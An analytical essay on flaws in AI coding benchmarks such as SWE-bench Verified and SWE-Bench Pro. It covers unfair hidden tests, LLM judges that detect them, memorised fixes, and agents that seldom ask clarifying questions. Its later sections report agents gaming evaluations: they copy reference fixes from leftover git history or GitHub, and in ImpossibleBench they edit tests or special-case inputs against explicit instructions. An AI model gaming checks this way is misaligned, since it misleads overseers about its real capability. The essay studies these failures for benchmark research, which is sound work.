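The audit may also have favored Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which helped find the tasks to repair and then appeared in the results. If a test rejected a reasonable patch by Opus 5, the audit could flag it, but a test that rejected only Google's Gemini models would have been easier to miss. The failure audit alone accounts for 39 of the 200 flagged tasks, which limits the possible advantage. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which played no part in that audit, scored 97.5 percent, above the 95.5 percent of the best GPT-5.6 system.

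The V2 team released its tasks and the grade of every run, so outsiders can investigate further. But OpenAI again published no labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra points out, so outsiders can't check which of the 200 or 249 tasks that OpenAI counted as broken were repaired, discarded or left alone by the V2 team.

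## Can overly specific tests be detected automatically?

A program can prove that a test is too weak. One method is to delete one piece of the reference fix and run the hidden tests on what remains. If the missing piece mattered and the tests still pass, they are too weak. *Veritas* (2026) applies this method in an audit of several benchmarks' graders. An incomplete fix received full marks on 36 of the 106 tasks it covered from DeepSWE, a benchmark whose creators wrote its tasks and tests from scratch.

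There is no automatic check for a test that is too strict, because a patch that fails the test may be wrong, and someone has to read the issue description to tell. *Veritas* reports both overly strict and overly lenient graders across six benchmarks. Lenient graders were more common, but this may partly be because leniency is much easier to prove.

Engineers can write correct patches by hand, as they did for SWE-Bench Pro V2, but that takes hours of skilled work. The automated judges that Aggarwal and Hu published in November 2026 require less human work.

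### What the judges decide

Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge whether tests are fair using Aggarwal and Hu's rule. Under this rule, the FAIL_TO_PASS tests are fair if every correct fix that a competent developer might plausibly write from the description would pass them. The rule excludes contrived fixes and fixes that repair only the exact example in the report.

The judges see the tests and what the agent is told, but not the reference fix or the rest of the code. The prompt tells them to list everything the tests require, including each function the tests call and each value, order, type and message they check. For each requirement, the judges decide whether the description settles it, convention or existing code settles it, or it is open. If it is open, they must describe a reasonable fix that would violate it or explain why there is none. They choose a score after completing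 these steps.

| Score | Meaning | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tests check what the description says, almost word for word | The issue says that clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
| 2 | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer | The issue says that 2.5 rounds to 2, and the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | The tests check visible behaviour but accept only one of several valid choices | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test requires one exact message |
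| 4 | The tests check how the developer wrote the fix | The issue says that saving a user crashes, and the test calls a private helper function and checks its result |

Each judge scores a task by its worst check. A score of 3 or 4 means that some reasonable correct fix would fail. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task only if both judges give it at least a 3.

The prompt sets a low threshold. Judges must give a 3 or 4 if they can describe one reasonable fix that would fail the tests, even if they expect most developers to do what the tests require. OpenAI's annotators could give the same test a harmless 1 if they decided that only an "unusual" solution would fail.

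### How often the judges are right

To measure accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu used tasks already known to be good or bad. The bad ones were 112 tasks that OpenAI's annotators had unanimously rejected because of the tests, and 75 that SWE-Bench Pro Verified had repaired for the same reason. The good ones were 157 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose tests no annotator had faulted. At least nine in ten of the 30 best public submissions had solved each of these 157 tasks, and the successful patches had to differ substantially from one another, so that agents were not all passing with the same fix.

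They tuned the prompt on 138 of the 344 tasks, froze it, and ran it once on the other 206.

| Who has to object | Known bad tasks flagged (of 112) | Known good tasks flagged (of 94) |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 100 (89%) | 4 (4%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 100 (89%) | 4 (4%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 105 (94%) | 17 (18%) |

On these tasks, the panel's results are identical to Claude's because GPT also raised every flag that Claude raised. Requiring a flag from both judges filters out GPT's extra false alarms, but using Claude alone would have done the same.

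*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) requires models to agree before it accepts a description, rather than before it flags one as faulty. Three models from different companies check whether the description gives an engineer everything needed to pass the hidden tests, and all three must approve it. As in OpenAI's screening, a single rejection is enough to block it. This suits someone building a benchmark, who can rewrite whatever the models reject. Aggarwal and Hu wanted to estimate how common the fault is, so false alarms mattered more to them.

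The judges caught 97 percent of the bad tasks from the original SWE-bench but only 78 percent of those from SWE-Bench Pro. Pro's descriptions already give many names, signatures and messages, so an unstated detail is harder to spot. A detailed prompt helped only modestly. On the 138 tuning tasks, the judges caught 81 percent of the bad tasks with the full prompt and 72 percent with a single paragraph that named the four scores without defining them.

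These accuracy tests used clear cases. Human reviewers had already considered every known bad task unfair, and nearly every leading agent could solve the known good ones. The judges agree less on ordinary tasks. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 on the 206 validation tasks and 0.61 across all of Verified. The judges disagreed about whether to flag 87 of Verified's 500 tasks, and nobody has measured which judge was right.

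### How common the fault is

Both judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23 percent) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in Pro (35 percent). Calling the two models on 1,343 tasks cost $94, or about 7 cents per task.

The share of flagged tasks is not quite the share of bad tasks, because the judges miss some and wrongly flag others. If a share b of the tasks is bad, and the judges flag 89 percent of bad tasks and 4 percent of good ones, then

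0.234 = 0.89b + 0.04(1 − b), so b ≈ 0.23.

The two kinds of error happen to cancel out. But the 4 percent comes from only 94 tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval extends up to 10 percent. If the true figure were 10 percent, b would be about 0.17, close to the 16.4 percent that OpenAI's engineers found in Verified.

On Pro, the judges flagged 258 tasks, many more than OpenAI did. OpenAI counted 200 and 249 broken tasks in its two reviews, but only about 170 and 180 if we exclude those whose main flaw was weak tests. The low threshold probably explains much of the gap, since the judges gave 143 of their flagged tasks a 3, the milder score, and the other 115 a 4.

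On Verified, the flagged tasks account for most of what the best agents get wrong. The 30 leading submissions solved 31 percent of the flagged tasks on average and 88 percent of the rest, so a typical submission fails about

117 × 0.69 ≈ 81 flagged tasks and 383 × 0.12 ≈ 46 others.

Flagged tasks are less than a quarter of the benchmark, but they supply 81 of these 127 failures, or about 64 percent.

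Some of the 81 failures would happen even with fair tests, because flagged tasks also tend to be harder. The study's success rates for each of OpenAI's difficulty levels allow a rough correction. If agents solved flagged tasks as often as unflagged tasks of the same rated difficulty, they would fail about 20 of them. That leaves about 61 failures per submission that the difficulty ratings don't explain. Overly specific tests are the obvious explanation, but the judges could be detecting some other feature of hard tasks that the ratings miss.

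### Loosening the tests

If good patches fail because of an unfair requirement, removing that requirement should let them pass. Aggarwal and Hu tested this on patches already published with the 30 submissions, without rerunning any agents. They used only patches that had failed at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test and no PASS_TO_PASS test, since a patch that breaks existing behaviour has other problems. This left 2,186 failed patches on 108 of the flagged tasks.

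Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests. It received the description, the tests, the reference fix and both judges' explanations, but none of the agents' patches. It was told to loosen only requirements that the description leaves open, and to refuse to edit if it disagreed with the judges. A typical edit replaces a check for an exact error message with a check for the error type, or a comparison that requires a fixed order with one that ignores order. The model could not add, rename or delete tests.

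Each edited set of tests had to meet three conditions:

- At least one FAIL_TO_PASS test still fails on the unfixed code.
- The reference fix still passes everything.
- Patches that solved the original task still solve it.

The first condition catches tests that have become empty, while the other two catch edits that break a test or make it stricter. None of them catches a test that has become somewhat too loose.

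Claude produced valid edits for 93 tasks and refused to edit the other 15. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61 percent) passed the loosened tests. Aggarwal and Hu also reran the original tests and counted only patches whose failure they could reproduce, so these passes are not just the result of a different software setup.

In pylint-4661, a user asked pylint to stop storing its data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a Linux convention instead. The issue says this convention puts such data under `~/.local/share`, but the hidden test requires the cache directory, which is elsewhere. None of the 30 submissions solved the task. The loosened test accepts any full path that names pylint, except the old folder or one directly in the home directory, and all 30 patches passed it.

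### What the forced edits show

Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so 61 percent means little without a comparison. Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, with 417 failed patches of the same kind. They told Claude that reviewers had found these tests fair, but still required it to loosen the one requirement that a correct fix written differently was most likely to miss. After these forced edits, 120 of the 417 patches (29 percent) passed.

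Five tasks produced 96 of those 120 passes. Aggarwal and Hu read a few of the patches for each of the five. In four tasks, these patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted check had covered, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. On the other 74 tasks, 8 percent of the patches passed.

Loosening flagged tests lets about twice as many patches pass as forced edits to unflagged tests do, which supports the flags. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 14 to 50 percentage points, because patches for the same task tend to pass or fail together. The difference is largest on tasks that none of the 30 submissions had solved. On those tasks, 73 percent of the regraded patches passed after Claude loosened flagged tests, but none of the 30 patches regraded after forced edits to unflagged tests passed. Those 30 patches may come from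 only one or two tasks.

The pass rate was 77 percent for edits of up to five lines and 66 percent for edits of 16 or more. If the 61 percent came only from deleting more of each test, the larger edits should have had the higher pass rate.

In another comparison, Claude received the same prompt for both groups, without the judges' explanations, and could refuse. It refused to loosen the tests for any of the 79 unflagged tasks but edited those for 82 of the 108 flagged ones, after which 49 percent of the failed patches passed. This is weaker than independent confirmation because Claude was also one of the two judges. When it declines to change a test that it had earlier judged to be fair, it is partly repeating its own verdict. The overlap matters more because Claude alone would have produced the same flags on the validation tasks. Having a model from a third company edit the tests would be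 a simple improvement.

### Why the extra points are an upper bound

If every newly passing patch counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 solved tasks, with a median of 45, and 28 of them would change rank. A submission that ran GPT-5.2 in a very simple agent would go from 359 solved tasks to 419 and from 23rd place to 14th.

These gains are too high to use as corrected scores, because a patch that passes the loosened tests may be wrong in the part they no longer check. The edited pylint test, for example, would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a temporary folder that nothing in the issue supports. Aggarwal and Hu read only a small sample of the newly passing patches, so they don't know how many are wrong.

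The forced edits allow a crude discount of the gains. If 29 percent of the patches on flagged tasks would also have passed after an unjustified edit, that leaves 32 percent of 2,186, or about 700 patches, which is 23 per submission instead of 45. This probably discounts too much, since most of the 29 percent comes from five tasks.

The upper bound also applies only to the tasks that Claude loosened. Correct patches may have failed on some of the 87 tasks that only one judge flagged, and on tasks where both judges missed the problem, but the range of 33 to 60 includes neither group.

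### Detectors that read something else

The judges do not have access to the codebase, so they may flag a detail that a neighbouring function already specifies, or accept a requirement that existing code makes hard to meet. Other detectors use different inputs and find different faults. For example, the detector in *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from patches that passed the tests.

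| Detector | What it reads | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Hu | Description and tests | Arbitrary values, messages, names and extra behaviour | Details that only the codebase can settle |
| Ding | Description and the names, paths and fixed values in the tests | Names and files that no agent could infer | Extra behaviour that uses only existing names |
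| SPICE | Issue, tests, reference fix and a map of the codebase | Vague issues and doubtful tests in general | The difference between tests that are too strict and too weak |
| Failure audit for SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Failed runs, patches and test logs | Faults that appear only when a patch fails | Faults that the chosen agents happen to get around |
| Yao and colleagues | Description, reference fix, tests and passing patches | Weak tests and unstated behaviour that no test checks | Overly specific tests |

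Ding's audit examines test code in five programming languages without running it. It checks whether the task description states each name, path or value that a test depends on and, if not, whether an agent could infer it. On held-out tasks, 89.2 percent of its findings were right, and it found 92.9 percent of the real gaps. This approach suits a task like pylint-4551, where every test fails because the description omits a function name. It is less suited to sympy-18199, where the tests for two undescribed issues call a function that already exists.

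In SWE-Milestone, the audit found that 25 of the 98 graded milestones had an unstated name or path that an agent could not infer. The affected parts of the code failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar parts without the problem. Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of agents, though the tests favoured agents that reproduce the original developers' names.

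Aggarwal and Hu report that on 110 tasks, SPICE matched the majority verdict of OpenAI's annotators 87.3 percent of the time for the issue and 68.5 percent for the tests. These figures are less impressive if the 110 tasks resemble the full sample, where, by the rough estimate given earlier, a majority objected to the issue in only 12 to 14 percent of tasks and to the tests in about 38 percent. A program that approved everything would then score about 87 percent on issues and 62 percent on tests. Separate rates for bad and good tasks are therefore more informative than a single accuracy figure.

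A judge that reads only the description and the tests would probably miss the same kinds of tasks as the text-only audit by Dan and colleagues, which missed 39 of the tasks their failure audit flagged.

Yao and colleagues use "underspecified" in a narrower sense than most. They assume that the official tests never require more than the description does, which rules out overly specific tests. They call a description underspecified if it only hints at behaviour that the reference fix includes but no official test checks. If more than half of the models usually omit that behaviour, they judge that an agent could not have inferred it, blame the description, and let the patch keep its passing grade.

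This rule uses a count instead of an argument about what developers would find obvious. The researchers acknowledge that the count can mislead. A model may identify the requirement but not implement it because training on tests never rewarded work the tests didn't check, and several models can share a misreading.

### Flagging a task and finding the fault

A detector can flag a bad task for the wrong reason. Park's *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026) measures how often this happens, using faults that benchmark makers acknowledged when they released corrected versions. Models were given the original tasks and asked to find the faults. Counting any flag on a faulty task as a success overstated the detection rate by up to 54 percentage points, compared with counting only flags that named the right fault. Under the stricter rule, GPT-5.4 found 35 to 60 percent of the faults.

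The result also weakens the case for having a detector run code as well as read it. When GPT-5.4 could run the benchmark's software, it tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own code. Google's Gemini mostly avoided this mistake.

Park's warning applies to the 89 percent in Aggarwal and Hu's study, because that figure counts a bad task as detected if both judges flag it for any reason. The loosening experiment partly addresses this concern. Claude edited the tests using the judges' explanations, and on 86 of the 93 tasks it edited, at least one patch that had failed then passed. In most cases, then, the requirement Claude removed had caused at least one patch to fail. It is still unknown whether the human reviewers had objected to the same requirement.

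### The opposite error

Loosening tests lets more wrong patches through, and SWE-bench Verified already accepts many. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) built PatchDiff, described in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, which writes tests to find differences between an agent's passing patch and the reference fix. It found a difference in 29.6 percent of passing patches, and of the 77 of these that they inspected by hand, 28.6 percent were certainly wrong. Yu and colleagues used UTBoost to find 26 Verified tasks with weak tests, and their added tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks. *SWE-ABS*, by Yu, Cao and colleagues, used stronger tests to reject 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches from 30 top agents. That is about 73 patches per agent, more than the roughly 44 per submission that Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would add, so correcting both errors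 could leave scores lower than they are now. However, stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Yao and colleagues point out that SWE-ABS takes its expected results from the reference fix, so its tests may penalise choices that the description leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. Their own cheaper method, which reuses a test written for one agent's patch on all the others, has a similar problem. Their full audit confirmed only about half of its rejections, and they attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified descriptions.

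## How do agents pass tests for requirements nobody told them?

The 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified solve an average of about 36 of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged. Aggarwal and Hu write that an agent could have met an unstated requirement by inferring the detail from the repository, guessing it, or recalling it from training. An agent can also find the published fix while working and copy it.

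The grade is the same in all four cases, and the patch often looks the same. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the missing details with and without access to the repository, and comparing models released at different times. A model that supplies a detail without seeing the code can't have inferred it from there. They left this experiment for future work, so most of the evidence comes from studies with other aims.

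### Inferring and guessing

Existing code sometimes contains most of the answer, as in the Astropy task where the developers changed only part of the old error message. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents fill in missing information. They took SWE-Bench Pro tasks that three reference models could all solve, deleted one or two pieces of information from each description, and ran agents on the shortened tasks several times. Of the 100 shortened tasks they selected, agents failed 31 in every run, had mixed results on 34, and passed 35 in every run. Pu and colleagues take the 35 consistent passes as a sign that agents reliably infer what is missing in those tasks.

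Agents may also have passed those 35 tasks because the hidden tests don't check the deleted detail, or because the models may have memorized the original fix, which is public. The researchers chose the 100 tasks to cover all three outcomes, so 35 percent is not an estimate of how often agents can fill a gap. Following the existing code can also backfire, as it does in django-16667.

If the code gives no hint, an agent can still pick the most common option. The best evidence for this is the four tasks that nearly every leading agent passes despite an arbitrary requirement. The successful patches differ too much in other respects for all the agents to have reproduced one memorised fix. The agents' choices probably match the developers' because models learn from the same public code that shaped the developers' habits.

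### Recalling the published fix

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and guessing is a poor explanation for that result. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. It lets a set of Django forms edit existing records without creating new ones.

In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the `edit_only` parameter and wrote that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are later releases of Django. It then wrote that the code it was given might predate the change, that it should add the parameter itself, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce `edit_only` in version 4.1. An agent might invent a suitable name, but it could not work out from the old code which future release would contain the parameter.

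OpenAI attributes this knowledge to Django's release notes. If that is right, the model could still have learned about the parameter from ordinary documentation even if SWE-bench had been removed from its training data. A human developer who uses a recent version of Django might know about the parameter too. OpenAI published the reasoning for only one of the 31 tasks, so the number that GPT-5.2 solved by recall is unknown.

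Even when a model's reasoning is available, it can be hard to tell whether the model recalled a fix or used general knowledge. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) gave agents shortened versions of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. For an issue about dates with two-digit years, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder listed, from memory, several standards for interpreting such years. It decided that the code's cutoff of 70 was the problem and wrote a correct fix without exploring much of the code. It may have known the standards well, but a model that partly remembered the fix could have produced the same reasoning.

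### What the contamination probes show

To see how far this went beyond GPT-5.2, OpenAI probed GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. For every task in Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw task-specific details out of the probed model. A judge model rated how much new information appeared, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI staff reviewed the strongest examples by hand and published one for each model.

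The three examples are not equally strong.

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the ID of django-11099, yet it produced the task's subject and the corrected pattern for valid usernames, down to the line numbers. Recall is hard to doubt here.
- **GPT-5.2** received an ID and part of a sentence, and wrote a check that makes a login function stop early if the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact reference fix, but GPT-5.2 put the check in a different place. In its version, the function would stop before looking for a username under another field name, such as an email address, so some valid logins would fail.
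- **Claude Opus 4.5** recited a comment and the lines below it from Astropy. The reference fix deletes those lines, so they were already in the old code that an agent would receive. The prompt had also revealed which behaviour the fix removed. This example shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy's source code, which is weaker evidence that it knew the fix.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports overall rates from a similar test with human judges. The judges split each issue into pieces and revealed them gradually, starting with the broadest. The models could not see the repository, the fix or the tests. Each model showed clear evidence of prior exposure on more than 65 percent of the Verified tasks and recalled specific content from the patch or tests on more than 18 percent (at least 90 tasks). The 65 percent figure includes tasks in which a model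 only named the right file or function, which someone familiar with Django could often do from the issue.

Neither set of probes measures how much recall raised the scores. A model may remember the fix for a task it could have solved anyway, or a fragment that does not help. OpenAI says models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, because they had information the underspecified tests required, but it gives no figure for the difference.

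Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect by disguising the repositories. They renamed files, classes and functions consistently, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and reworded the issues, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. They then translated the agents' changes back and graded them with the original tests. Scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for three models. A fourth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, but they ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of exposure. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the issue had little effect. In django-11999, an agent needed 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one to arrive at the same patch.

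Renaming removes a model's familiarity with a codebase, which is different from memory of a particular fix, and it also removes information that the names carry. For example, one substitution turns Django's `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, which tells a reader less about what the class does. To check whether the disguise made tasks harder in itself, Chen and colleagues tried it with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. The model solved 19 of them with or without the disguise. On Verified, the disguise had reduced the same model's passes by about a quarter, but a similar reduction here would be fewer than five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

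These experiments show that models remember a good deal about Verified, and the `edit_only` case shows that a model can use such knowledge to meet an unstated requirement. But none of the experiments reports results separately for tasks with unstated requirements, so how many points this adds to a score is still unknown.

### Retrieving the fix during the task

OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation when it probed models on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete reference fix word for word. But some agents could find the fixes while they worked, without having memorised them.

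An agent can find the missing requirements in the repository itself, because rolling a project back does not always remove its later history from the agent's copy. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Verified run in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the later fix for django-16950. The agent noted that the codebase did not yet contain the fix, then made the same change, including the developers' comments.

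*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured how removing the leftover history affected scores on SWE-Bench Pro. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) did the same for the 300 tasks of SWE-bench-Multilingual, where an earlier cleanup had covered only the Python projects. None of the eight models in the *Claw-SWE-Bench* comparison scored higher after the removal.

| Benchmark | Model | Change after removing later history |
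|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | −6.87 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.66 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | −3.32 points |
| SWE-bench-Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | −8.0 points |
| SWE-bench-Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | −5.0 points |
| SWE-bench-Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | −2.0 points |

The drop in score does not measure how many fixes a model copied. GPT-5.4 directly opened the commit with the fix in 5.33 percent of its SWE-Bench Pro runs, or about 39 tasks, but its score fell by only about 24 tasks, presumably because it could solve some of those tasks without help. Opus 4.6 directly opened the commit with the fix in about 34 tasks, but its score fell by about 50. It may have seen some fixes in other ways, and part of the difference may be chance.

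Agents with internet access had a second source, the project's public page. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. Copying was therefore often unnecessary, but the model may not have worked out those 237 fixes itself. As Dan and colleagues acknowledge, blocking the network does not stop a model from using what it memorised in training.

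They also report a larger effect from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the other repair of the benchmark. With leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes, a net loss of 171 tasks, or 23 points. Rerunning an unchanged experiment should turn about as many passes into failures as failures into passes, so chance probably explains only a small part of the 186.

### Do unstated requirements drive agents to copy?

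Knowing the original fix helps an agent more when the issue leaves out a requirement. The leading submissions solve 88 percent of unflagged Verified tasks and 31 percent of flagged ones, so copying every reference fix could add at most 12 percentage points on the first group and 69 on the second. Some of the gap exists because flagged tasks are also harder, but it is consistent with Ding's finding that tests for unstated names favour agents that reproduce the names the developers chose.

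Agents don't necessarily copy because of unstated requirements. An agent can't see the hidden tests, so it usually has no evidence that its own correct fix would fail. It might suspect a gap in the description, as GPT-5.2 did in the `edit_only` case, or it might have learned in earlier training that looking up the fix helps. Otherwise, sound and flawed tasks look much the same to the agent while it works on them.

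The counts also show that copying extends well beyond tasks with this flaw. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 258 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Even if the model that copied 351 solutions copied one for every flagged task, the other 93 would be for tasks the judges did not flag. The judges miss some overly specific tests, especially on this benchmark, but probably not enough to account for all 93.

Dan and colleagues found the same behaviour after they repaired the descriptions. When they left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the repository of the project it was supposed to fix. It didn't need to, since it solves 99.4 percent of these tasks with the network closed. Some of this may be ordinary habit, since developers often read a project's history and look up its newer versions.

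Comparing the 32 runs with the earlier 351 copies can't show whether better descriptions reduced copying, because one figure counts contacts with a website and the other counts copied solutions. Dan and colleagues also don't name the model that made the copies. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give the same agent a description with and without the missing detail and count how often it looked for the original fix in each case.

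### Asking, the route these benchmarks close

In SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro, the agent can't ask anyone about an unclear description. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that would have asked.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested how much agents gain by asking questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 500 Verified issues as short summaries without the important details, and a second copy of GPT-4o played a user who had the full text. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, they solved up to 74 percent more issues than when they had only the summary. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the score it achieved with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent.

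The agents rarely asked questions when left to decide for themselves. In a separate test, each agent received either a full issue or a summary and could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate, failed to ask about 44 percent of the summaries. When the prompt stated that success depended on asking, it failed to ask about 18 percent of the summaries and asked unnecessarily about only 3 percent of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three prompts.

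Newer models have the same weakness. Pu and colleagues found that agents recovered much of their lost performance when they could ask a simulated user questions, but GPT-5.2 asked too often and Gemini models too rarely. Vague wording could be worse than a missing detail. An agent might notice that a file name was missing, but when the task referred vaguely to "the file", it often made a confident wrong assumption about which file was meant.

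Trinh et al. built a harder benchmark from 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Human annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five details in each task, and a simulated colleague supplied a detail only if the agent asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with all details given | Solved when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about |
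|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

The design makes the collapse look worse than each individual decision. An agent needs every missing detail to pass. If it asks about each of four details with a probability of 0.35, independently of the others, it gets all four in

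0.35⁴ ≈ 1.5 percent

of attempts, or at least once in three attempts about 4.4 percent of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, which excludes gaps that an agent could fill by inference or a lucky guess. The last column is therefore the more useful measure, and it is still low. In some failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted a patch anyway.

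Models can be trained to ask for missing details. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, rewarding each useful question, penalizing each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a reward for the share of missing details the model found. The model then asked better questions and solved more of the tasks held back from training. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. *CONTRA* (October 2026), which uses a different benchmark, ClarifyCodeBench, reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask still miss necessary questions. Its own method first searches broadly for possible questions, then removes the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than three other methods, for agents built on four models including GPT-5.5.

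In all of these experiments, the simulated person already has the answer. The user in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study knows the original issue and the early discussion, and replies "I don't have that information" to questions about anything else. That user could not tell an agent to name a function `get_annotation`, and neither could the person who reported the pylint issue, because the developers chose that name while writing the fix. A maintainer could have settled whether scikit-learn's `copy` option should work or disappear. But if an agent had asked for the exact wording of the warning, a sensible maintainer might have replied that any clear message would do, and the hidden test would still have rejected nearly every clear message.

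## When is cheating the only way to pass?

The hidden test for scikit-learn's `copy` warning rejects nearly every clear message, but a patch with the one message it accepts also satisfies the issue. The set S of patches that satisfy the task therefore still overlaps with the set T of patches that the tests accept. Even if the overlap is small, an honest solver can write a patch in it through luck or good inference, so a pass does not prove cheating.

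*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) calls a task conflicted when no implementation can satisfy both the description and the tests, so S and T have no patch in common. Every patch that passes the tests then violates the description. This includes the reference fix, because the benchmark's makers keep only tasks whose reference fix passes. Either the developers made a mistake in their code, or the description is wrong.

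### Contradictions that nobody planned

In the SWE-Bench Pro task flipt-cd2f3b0, the tests require a bug that the developers introduced by accident and later fixed. Rules in Flipt, a feature-flag tool, can check whether a value "is one of" or "is not one of" the items in a list. In the version the benchmark took its tests from, the second check behaves exactly like the first. One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4. The answer should be true, but the test requires false.

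The only way to pass this task is to write a check that does the opposite of what its name means. An agent that follows the instructions gets a zero, the same score as an agent that submits nothing. Explaining the problem in its final message doesn't help, because no person reads that message.

The webclients task is less clear-cut. Dan and colleagues discarded it because the interface declares an `Element`, which is one part of a web page, while the test passes a `Document`, which is the whole page. But JavaScript doesn't check declared types when a program runs, and the two kinds of object share many functions, so code written for an `Element` could happen to work on a `Document`. S and T would then overlap. Code that uses something only an `Element` has would fail the test, even though it follows the interface.

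Ordinary projects contain contradictions too. Biyani and Dvijotham searched GitHub for reports of wrong tests in Python projects from the first nine months of 2026 and confirmed 22 cases. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) came across another in a control set of unaltered programming problems, where one test contradicted the function's description. The agents could see this test, and in three runs they changed their code to pass it.

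### Contradictions built on purpose

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created contradictions in *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often agents cheat. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems that each need only one function. Claude Sonnet 4 then altered each task's tests in two ways.

- A **one-off** variant changes one expected result. If the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, the altered test might require it to say that 7 is not prime.
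- A **conflicting** variant keeps the original check and adds a second one that requires a different result for the same input. No ordinary function can pass both, because it gives the same answer each time.

Zhong and colleagues ran the altered SWE-bench tests on the unfixed code and on the reference fix, and discarded any variant that either version passed. After this and other checks, 349 SWE-bench tasks remained, alongside 103 LiveCodeBench problems.

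Agents could read and edit the tests, and they could submit several times and were told which tests had failed. The main prompt told them not to modify the tests. If a test conflicted with the task, they were to stop and explain the error rather than write code to pass it. An agent that passes has therefore ignored an explicit instruction, so the researchers treat the pass rate as a cheating rate, which should ideally be zero.

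| Model | One-off SWE-bench tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On SWE-bench, models cheated more on the tasks that were easier in their original form, so difficulty does not explain the high cheating rates there.

The models cheated in four ways: editing the tests, treating the tested input as a special case, changing how the program compares values, and tracking earlier calls so that the same input gives different results. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests in the conflicting variants, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

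When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, though the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but left the other three cheating methods open. Letting agents end the task by asking for human help also reduced cheating in some models. On the conflicting SWE-bench variants, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

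### Measurements from 2026

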